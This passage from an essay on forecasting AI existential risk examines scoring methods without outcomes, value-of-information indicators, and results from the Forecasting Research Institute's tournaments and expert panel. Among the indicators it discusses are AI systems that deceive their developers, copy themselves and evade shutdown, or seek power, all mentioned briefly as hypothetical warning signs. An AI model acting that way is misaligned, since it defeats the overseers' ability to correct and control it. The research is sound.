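People could check the forecasts of total deaths. The forecasters' combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Ordinary scoring might have produced the same errors, since other projections for 2020 were similar at the time. Still, people can agree closely about which policies work best while badly underestimating the epidemic.

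Afterwards, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at about 15%.

### Predicting others in the AI risk tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave their own forecasts and, on some questions, separately predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say. The people who predicted others best were much less worried about extinction. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports their estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100:

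| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

Clancy infers that people who can predict their opponents' forecasts plausibly understand the opposing arguments best, which makes their own low estimates more credible. This is one of Clancy's three reasons for thinking there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters, not the experts, are right about the danger from engineered viruses.

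The same pattern could appear even if no one understood anyone else's views. If two experts both assume that everyone agrees with them, one might put the risk of extinction at 1.1% and the other at 32%. The actual medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so the first expert would miss them by 0.1 and 4.9 percentage points, and the second by 31 and 26. The first would look far better at predicting others only because most people gave low numbers. The tournament's participants did make this kind of mistake, and those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

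This can't be the whole explanation. An expert who believed 3% and assumed that everyone agreed would have come closer to the two medians overall than one who believed 1.1%. So the experts who predicted best were less worried than this mistake alone would suggest, perhaps because they did understand the superforecasters' case. But each fifth of the experts contained fewer than 20 people, so a few unusual answers could have moved the figures a lot.

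Another defence of the inference is that skill at predicting others indicates general forecasting skill. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scoring people on their predictions of a crowd evaluates forecasters almost as well as scoring them on outcomes. But if general skill also led people to low estimates of extinction, the participants who did best on the tournament's 38 resolved questions should have been less worried too. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks, though 38 questions may be too few to reveal a weak connection.

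Skill at forecasting ordinary questions also may not carry over to questions about extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that most evidence about how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. The superforecasters who were best and worst at predicting others gave forecasts of about 0.4% and 7%, both well below that range.

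A panel of superforecasters can be a poor guide to AI in particular. They gave only a 2.3% probability to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. A participant who privately thought this was 30% likely, but knew what the superforecasters would say, should have answered 2.3% to get the best score for predicting them. Scored against the outcome, 2.3% gets a worse Brier score (0.95) than 30% does (0.49).

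Finally, in the later stages of the tournament, the organisers put superforecasters and experts into the same discussions and showed them other groups' forecasts. Participants could read what their opponents believed, so they could predict it well without much insight into the reasons behind it. The data support the claim that very worried people tended to misjudge what others thought, but they are weak evidence about how large the risk is.

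### Truth serum and self-resolving markets

In 2004, Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, one method of rewarding people for reporting what only they know. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted.

For example, suppose 30% of respondents say that the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 5%, and everyone had predicted that only 20% would. The bonus for that answer is ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and the bonus for the opposite answer is ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than other people predict. They can therefore expect a bonus for an honest answer even if they are in a minority. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys,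 though an honest opinion can still be wrong.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that needs no outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives a score for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, with the final forecast standing in for the truth. If the previous forecast was q₀, the forecaster says q, and the final forecast is r, the score is

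r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Someone who raises a forecast from 10% to 20% gains about 0.13 if the market ends at 30%, and loses about 0.08 if it ends at 5%. Someone who copies the previous forecast always gets zero, even if everyone else copies it too.

A forecaster who trusts later forecasters to be honest does not know what they will discover, but should expect their discoveries not to move the forecast up or down on average. The forecaster's best estimate of the final forecast is therefore their own belief. The forecaster might still try to mislead whoever comes last, but this will not improve their score if enough people with independent evidence come in between.

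The proof assumes that everyone is perfectly rational, starts from the same probabilities, and knows this about everyone else. It also assumes that, given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's. People who forecast AI risk often read the same papers and talk to each other, and they don't seem to start from the same probabilities. Srinivasan and colleagues build on a theorem by Robert Aumann, under which rational people with the same starting probabilities can't knowingly go on disagreeing. But the tournament's experts and superforecasters knew each other's views and disagreed for months.

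### Scoring against later forecasts

An organiser could also score today's forecasts against what people say in five or ten years, when they should know more. If forecasters in 2031 respond sensibly to new evidence, someone who puts the risk at 20% today should expect the 2031 forecasts to average 20%, and will score best by reporting 20%. But if they expect forecasters in 2031 to say 5% because AI risk has gone out of fashion, they will score best by reporting 5%. Forecasters in 2031 may also be trying to predict what forecasters will say in 2036.

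*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, August 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting platform that would routinely score forecasters this way. The proposal borrows from futures markets, where traders settle gains and losses every day at the current price and can sell their positions before the contract ends. AI would turn loose predictions about 2050 into precise claims. The platform would then score these claims periodically against near-term indicators and the consensus of later forecasters, and people could sell their positions instead of waiting until 2050.

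Zhang and colleagues admit that comparing long-range predictions to futures has a serious weakness. The price of an oil future has to meet the price of real oil when the contract expires, and traders profit by closing any gap. A prediction about 2050 has no such anchor until then, so noise and sentiment may dominate its price. They propose adding methods like the Bayesian truth serum as an "artificial anchor", but this anchor consists of other people's opinions, which the same sentiment may have influenced. They also warn that forecasters who rely on similar AI models will make similar mistakes, and suggest rewarding those whose forecasts are less correlated with everyone else's.

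Even the final price of a bet on human extinction is no use as an anchor, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Traders who looked ahead would pay almost nothing for such a bet today, however large the risk.

### What agreement can measure

Reciprocal scoring, the truth serum and a self-resolving market would give each forecaster the same score whether the true chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.1% or 30%, as long as forecasters had the same evidence and opinions in both cases. These methods can reward people for working hard, learning the public evidence and anticipating other views, and they can expose careless outliers. But they can't detect a mistake that most skilled forecasters share, and they penalize a lone forecaster who is right for reasons the others don't know or accept.

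In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They call scores based on other forecasters a "silver standard" and would trust them only if they reduced noise or bias, or helped to predict events that people can check. They would therefore pair every question, whether it resolves within a few years or in the distant future, with one about the other team's median. Organisers could then see how well scores based on other forecasters agree with scores based on outcomes as the horizon grows.

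Proponents of reciprocal scoring expect its forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly at long horizons than those made under ordinary scoring, because forecasters get their results at once. They illustrated this with projected curves, not data. Their 2021 experiment compared the two kinds of incentive over less than four weeks.

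## Choosing near-term indicators of long-term risk

Organisers can also get early evidence about forecasts for 2100 by asking about nearer events. An indicator is a question that resolves within years and should be informative about a distant "ultimate question", such as whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. Its answer depends on what happens, not on other forecasters' opinions, so an organiser can score it in the usual way.

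Question writers have to trade rigour against relevance because, as Karger and colleagues foresaw, the questions that are easiest to judge often have little to do with the ultimate question. Anyone will be able to look up the price of computing power in 2028, but two people could forecast it perfectly and still disagree a hundredfold about the probability of extinction. Whether AI systems will want power matters much more, but people would argue about how to tell.

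The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's near-term questions were rigorous but turned out not to be very relevant to long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were similarly accurate on these questions, which doesn't help anyone choose between their forecasts of extinction.

### From warning signs to conditional trees

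Many people who worry about AI have an informal list of warning signs, such as an AI that deceives its developers or an accident that kills thousands. An organiser can turn the list into forecasting questions and treat each "yes" as bad news, but nobody has specified how bad each "yes" would be, or whether a third adds anything once the first two have happened. The tournament's organisers asked experts for fairly unstructured comments on draft questions. McCaslin and colleagues think this improved the questions but did not identify the most informative ones.

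They propose drawing a conditional tree instead. Each branching point is an event, and each branch shows how much the event happening, or not happening, would change the probability of the ultimate outcome. In their made-up medical example, learning that someone is vaccinated halves their chance of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. An initial chance of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%. The events need only be evidence about the outcome, not causes of it.

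The researchers built trees for AI in the 24 interviews mentioned earlier, each about an hour long. They first asked each person for their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They then asked which event, with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030, would raise that probability the most. Next, they asked the person to suppose that event had happened and say what could happen by 2050 to raise the probability further, and then by 2070. Some interviewees expected AI to progress too quickly for these dates and chose earlier ones. Despite the 10% rule, people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones.

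### The value of information

An alarming event is a poor indicator if it almost certainly won't happen, because forecasters will probably learn nothing from it. An indicator's value of information (VOI) is the amount by which a forecaster expects its outcome to reduce their uncertainty about the ultimate question. VOI therefore depends on both how likely the event is and how much the outcome would change the forecaster's mind.

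Let P(U) be the forecaster's probability for the ultimate question and P(c) their probability that the indicator resolves "yes". P(U|c) is what they would think about the ultimate question after a "yes", and P(U|not c) after a "no". Then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D equals the average loss in log score for someone who should believe q but continues to report p. VOI is therefore the improvement in log score that the forecaster expects from learning the answer.

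Forecasters usually give only the first three probabilities needed. The fourth follows from them, because the two possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) ÷ (1 − P(c))

The most informative answer possible would settle the ultimate question itself. Its VOI equals the forecaster's whole uncertainty, which statisticians call entropy:

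H = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

Dividing VOI by H gives the percentage of the maximum, which is the share of the uncertainty that the indicator is expected to remove. This allows comparisons between people with very different estimates, since someone who puts the risk at 25% has about 70 times as much uncertainty to remove as someone who puts it at 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly good indicator. A forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and gives the indicator a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. D is 0.123 for the first change and 0.0057 for the second, so

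VOI = 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 = 0.029

The forecaster's total uncertainty is 0.562, so the indicator should remove about 5% of it. Measuring the improvement with the Brier score gives almost the same share, 4.7%.

The table compares this example with two invented indicators, for a forecaster who starts at 25% each time.

| Indicator | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Uncertainty removed |
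|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published example | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 5.2% |
| Shocking but very unlikely event | 1% | 90% | 24.3% | 1.7% |
| Even odds, but barely relevant | 50% | 26% | 24% | 0.05% |

The shocking event would be a good alarm, and Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags". But the forecaster expects to learn more from the first indicator, because it will change their estimate noticeably whichever way it resolves.

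### Are interviews better than popular questions?

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, spent about a minute rating each one. The researchers chose most of the finalists using these ratings and colleagues' guesses about what worried experts would think. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each finalist. They also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

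Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). The interview questions reduced the raters' uncertainty by about 1.2%, and the popular ones by a little over 0.1%. Among questions that resolve between 2031 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and raters this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

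Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions, with four to six answering each. The table gives the average percentage of uncertainty removed for selected questions.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over 1 million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
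| Developers shut down a costly AI for seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens are feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI investment with little sign of safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The comparison with popular questions was not quite fair. The interview questions had mostly survived a selection in which the eight raters took part, while the researchers chose the popular ones only for their popularity. People who write questions for forecasting sites also aren't usually trying to find indicators of extinction. And the experts might have reached a different conclusion, since they rated one of the popular questions third out of the 13 they saw. The study does support the idea that asking people what would change their minds finds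 questions that forecasting sites neglect. About 20% of the topics in the interview questions were concrete harms from AI, compared with 7% on the sites.

A question needs ratings from both experts and superforecasters, because the same answer can move their estimates of the risk in opposite directions. One example is whether aligned AGI, meaning AGI that reliably does what people intend, will exist by 2070. If it doesn't, the experts would on average multiply their estimate by 1.5, presumably because they would expect an unaligned AGI instead. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest this is because they would take it as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

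### Making a vague fear checkable

The question about administrative disempowerment began as a worry, described earlier, that AI would lock "lots of people" out of control of their own lives. The finished question covers loss of access to money or elections, along with several other restrictions by AI systems. It resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems limit the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents, or the internet access of more than 10%, for at least three months. It also resolves "yes" if they legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

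Both the experts and the superforecasters rated the question of whether AI will cause an "administrative disempowerment" as the most informative of those that resolve by 2030. The experts put the chance at 37% on average, and the superforecasters at 16%. Manifold's play-money market, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, was at 34%, but very few people had traded.

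However, the superforecasters' high rating came almost entirely from one person, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's estimated extinction risk therefore came from cases where the event occurs, and the question removed 25% of their uncertainty. The other seven gave the event an 18% chance on average, but if it happened, three would not change their extinction estimates and one would lower theirs. The average rating among these seven was only about 0.5%.

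People could discover only by adding thresholds and a date to the original worry that most of these superforecasters expected to be nearly as relaxed about extinction after the event as before it.

The best question in the study, about AI killing over a million people by 2050, also got its 6.34% largely from one person's strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the average by arguing that one unusual person in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable, but it means the rankings could easily change with a different group of eight people.

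### Looking for indicators that both sides accept

Neither side in the 2022 tournament materially changed the other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

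The worried group and the sceptics read background material, debated online and held about 35 moderated video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. Both groups could do this well by the end, but they still disagreed about the risk. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible indicators, which they called cruxes. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the most promising and spent about an hour on each of four. The table shows some of the indicators that mattered most to each group. Each figure is a separate median, so figures in the same row may come from different people.

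| Indicator, by 2030 | Group | Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Worried | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Worried | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.04% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Worried | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.51% |
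| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |

Each group's best indicator was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This is a sensible indicator, since those people would presumably have a reason, but a poor test of who is right, because it only measures more opinions. If each expert waits for the others to change their minds, good evidence could go unused.

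Several popular topics had no value to the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Some of the questions may have been badly written, though. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals, but a question about published demonstrations of this also scored zero, partly because some participants thought such papers were easy to produce.

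### Would the answers bring people together?

An indicator can be very informative to one person without reducing their disagreement with someone else, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much closer together two people's estimates should be after an indicator resolves. If a and b are their probabilities for the ultimate question, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a), the sum of what each would gain in log score by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. VOD is their current disagreement minus the expected disagreement after the indicator resolves.

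The best shared indicator was whether testers would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The testers could be ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or any project with similar aims. This question was the most unifying for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant.

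The researchers illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Risk now | Chance of the finding | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (worried) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake are now 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would react much more than Blake, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. A compromise between their two forecasts gives "yes" a 22% chance, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than now. Measured by VOD, which uses logarithms, the reduction is 5.35% of their disagreement.

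Even this small gain depends on the compromise. The gap should not shrink on average under Yael's probabilities, since it is inconsistent to expect new evidence to move your own estimate in a particular direction. It should shrink by nearly two points under Blake's, because Blake is more confident than Yael that testers will find nothing and expects that result to reassure Yael.

The worried group's favourite indicator would be more likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. If the named researchers halve their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6%, much closer to the sceptics'. But the sceptics gave this only a 3% chance, and if it doesn't happen, the worried participant's estimate would rise to 32% while the sceptics' stayed the same. For the typical pair, the disagreement should grow by about 10%.

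### Nobody scores the promises

An organiser can score a forecast that testers will find a self-replicating AI by 2030, but must wait until at least 2100 to score Yael's claim that such a finding would make the risk 30.5%. An indicator's value of information (VOI) therefore depends on claims that can't be shown to be wrong for decades. A high VOI means that a forecaster expects the indicator to change their mind. That helps explain the forecaster's views, but the indicator may have nothing to do with the real risk.

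These statements are also hard to make. Forecasters in the conditional trees study often contradicted themselves at first by estimating a higher risk from one path than in total, and the researchers had to ask them to try again. Conditional questions are also ambiguous. If the US government made companies test their models, the tests might reduce the risk, but the law might also be a sign that AI had become frightening. Most participants in the collaboration seem to have considered both, but someone who thought only about the tests would give a different answer even if they agreed about everything else.

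Researchers can check whether people later do what they promised, but the little evidence so far isn't encouraging. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The questions they had rated had not yet reached their deadlines, and McCaslin and colleagues think the change may have come from events in those months or from working through scenarios. In the collaboration, six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how politicians and the public had responded to AI. People's estimates can evidently change a good deal for reasons that the questions chosen as indicators don't cover.

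Researchers in other fields also find it hard to say whether they have changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave answers the researchers classified as "complicated". One respondent objected that scientists' prior beliefs "are not relevant for science".

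A forecaster who wants to avoid a promised update usually can. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people may imagine different events when they read the same question. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a program that meets the criteria on a technicality. If the question resolves "yes", the sceptic can say that this was not the kind of resistance they had in mind. Clear resolution criteria can establish that an event happened, but not how much it should matter. Asking forecasters beforehand to describe the mildest event that would still change their minds would leave less room for this excuse.

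### When an indicator becomes a target

Publishing an indicator can make it less informative. Suppose governments decide to restrict any AI that testers find able to copy itself and evade shutdown. Companies would have a reason to train their models to fail that particular test, or to give the testers less access. If testers found no such AI by 2030, Yael would lower her estimate to 19.4% as promised, even though the result would be much weaker evidence than she had assumed.

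Indicators that depend on a few people's opinions are even easier to influence. Three of five named researchers could settle the worried group's favourite question by announcing new numbers, and they would know others were waiting for them to do so.

Conversely, a frightening test result might persuade companies to take precautions that make a catastrophe less likely, in which case a "yes" should raise people's estimates of the risk by less than they expected. Organisers could keep some indicators secret to avoid both problems, but then the public could not hold anyone to them. Using several indicators that would be hard to manipulate all at once seems better.

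### Why the yield is small

The 5% may reflect the indicators' short horizon rather than a flaw in the method. Most of the collaboration's indicators resolve by 2030, while the ultimate question is about 2100, so perhaps no question could do much better. The worried experts in the conditional trees study rated questions for 2050 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those for 2030 (5.9% of their uncertainty removed, against 0.63%; p = .043). If they are right, most of the useful evidence won't arrive until after 2030. The superforecasters saw hardly any difference (1.5% against 1.2%).

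Sceptics' low estimates limit how likely they can expect a large upward revision to be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%. The two groups also started from very different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that things usually change slowly, while the worried participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. No test result from the next few years is likely to decide between those starting points, and some pessimists expect no clear warning at all.

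The method could still explain some of the shortfall. Participants considered most of the 33 indicators for only ten minutes each, and better ones may be among the 200 or more they never forecast. Indicators also did better for individuals than for groups. The median sceptic's best indicator removed 9.5% of their uncertainty, and the median worried participant's removed 5.3%, but the best indicator differed from person to person.

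Combining indicators should also help, though their percentages can't simply be added up, because one event often makes another less surprising. In the conditional trees study, seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions about administrative disempowerment, feasible pathogens, a power-seeking AI and a million deaths. On average, they would think extinction 10.7 times as likely as they do now if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. Watching all four would therefore be much more informative than watching any one, but the last of them won't resolve until 2050.

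To find out whether the subject or the method is to blame, researchers could build trees for an ultimate question that resolves in two or three years, then check whether the indicators that people rated highly improved their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend trying subjects where the answers come sooner, and mention that the institute has run one such experiment on baseball games.

### The indicators in late 2026

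Most of the questions in both studies have deadlines in 2030 or later, so it is too early for nearly all of them to resolve "no". In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues put the ultimate question and four of the best indicators on Metaculus. A Manifold market on the power-seeking question, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, was open at 66%, with little trading. The study's superforecasters gave an average of 38%, and its experts 54%. The main ratings in both studies date from 2023, and the researchers suggest asking participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved.

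A question can resolve "yes" before its deadline, though, and one probably has. Participants in the collaboration forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median worried participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

By the participants' own account, this should hardly affect their views on catastrophe. In 2023 the median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no". The median worried participant expected to put it at 20% after a "yes", instead of about 24%. Both groups badly underestimated how soon AI would be able to do this. The institute could ask the 22 participants before 2030 whether they still think it matters so little.

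## What near-term AI forecasts have shown so far

Enough near-term questions about AI have now resolved to compare forecasters' accuracy with their views on catastrophe. So far, the most accurate forecasters don't mostly agree about the long-term danger. If they did, that would be a reason to believe them. Nearly all the resolved questions are about AI's capabilities or revenue. Forecasting harm is different, because someone can expect very capable AI and still think it will be safe.

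### The first 38 answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of the 38 questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament whose answers were known. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the progress that occurred on three benchmarks, and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

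| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities were between two and four times the superforecasters'. If these were four unrelated yes-or-no questions, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But better language models push up all four results, so the evidence is probably closer in strength to that from a single question. Even the experts, though, gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

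The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The specialists in both fields expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from general optimism about their own subject rather than a better understanding of it.

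Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Participants had little chance to do better than a trend line on these questions.

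Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though not enough to beat the trend rule. That is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one member's opinion. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement about extinction from AI, where the two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight.

### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

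This is fairly good evidence against a strong connection between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk. If the best forecasters had nearly all been sceptics, or nearly all been worried, a sample of 169 people would probably have shown it. A weaker connection could easily have gone unnoticed, because a score on 38 questions depends a lot on luck. Suppose the true correlation is −0.3, so that better forecasters tend to worry less, and skill explains a quarter of the variation in scores. The correlation between scores and risk estimates would then be only about −0.15, which is borderline statistically significant with 169 people.

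Recruiting more participants would not solve this, because they would all face the same 38 outcomes. If one breakthrough decides several AI questions, everyone who leaned towards fast progress scores better on all of them, whether or not they had good reasons. Scores on the AI questions alone would be more relevant to AI risk, but four closely related results are not enough to rank 169 people reliably.

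The participants were also a select group, so comparing them with each other shows little about the value of forecasting skill in general, much as comparing professional basketball players would show little about whether height helps in basketball.

The null result means that these scores give no reason to prefer the sceptics or the worried, not that the two sides are equally likely to be right. People who trusted the superforecasters on extinction because of their short-range record should perhaps trust them a little less, since the experts matched them on the tournament's own short-range questions and did better on AI.

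AI forecasters may provide larger samples. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander says the next task is to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of question, such as conditional ones. An AI can answer thousands of questions at many horizons, which would make the decline much easier to measure, but researchers would still have to wait for the long-range questions to resolve.

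### The expert panel

The tournament's questions were asked once, in 2022. The institute has asked new ones about every month since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to continue for three years. The panel's launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), argues that little earlier work had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry experts work at five leading AI companies. Members give written reasons for their forecasts, and the institute repeats some questions to see who changes their mind.

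One stated aim is accountability, and most of the questions are precise enough for that. A broader question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panel members would say, in December 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. A reader objected that someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario, and someone who is 99% sure of it, would both answer "30%". The institute corrected its report within weeks. The question can still be scored in 2030, but only as a prediction of the panel's opinions.

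The table compares some forecasts with results. The time horizon is the length of task at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Median expert | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | Median expert | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
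| Time horizon, end of 2026 | Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI models on difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 was a score of 33%. AI reached that level about five years early. However, a commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which the winning model solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so one or two lucky solutions could make a forecast look badly wrong.

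The time horizon forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey opened, the best time horizon result was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, the evaluator METR had measured a new Anthropic model at just over three hours. That increase was most of the growth the panel expected by the end of the year.

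On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, 23% of the panel's experts and 6% of the public expected AI to solve nearly everything by the end of 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and a quarter gave 81% or more. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. A forecast of 30% therefore gets a Brier score of 0.49, and a forecast of 81% gets 0.04.

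All these comparisons were made before the forecasts' deadlines, which biases them towards finding underestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so by October a forecast for December may already have proved too low, but it can't yet have proved too high. Similarly, the Millennium Prize question could resolve "yes" in 2026 but could not resolve "no" before 2040. The gaps on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are too large for this bias to explain, but it makes a list of early misses look more one-sided than the full record will.

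The panel members' views are changing. In spring 2026 the institute repeated its first question about AI's impact on society by 2040, which uses a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters now expect an eight-hour time horizon by 2028, and the experts expect it by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts about AI progress, so a person's group is a poor guide to what they expect now.

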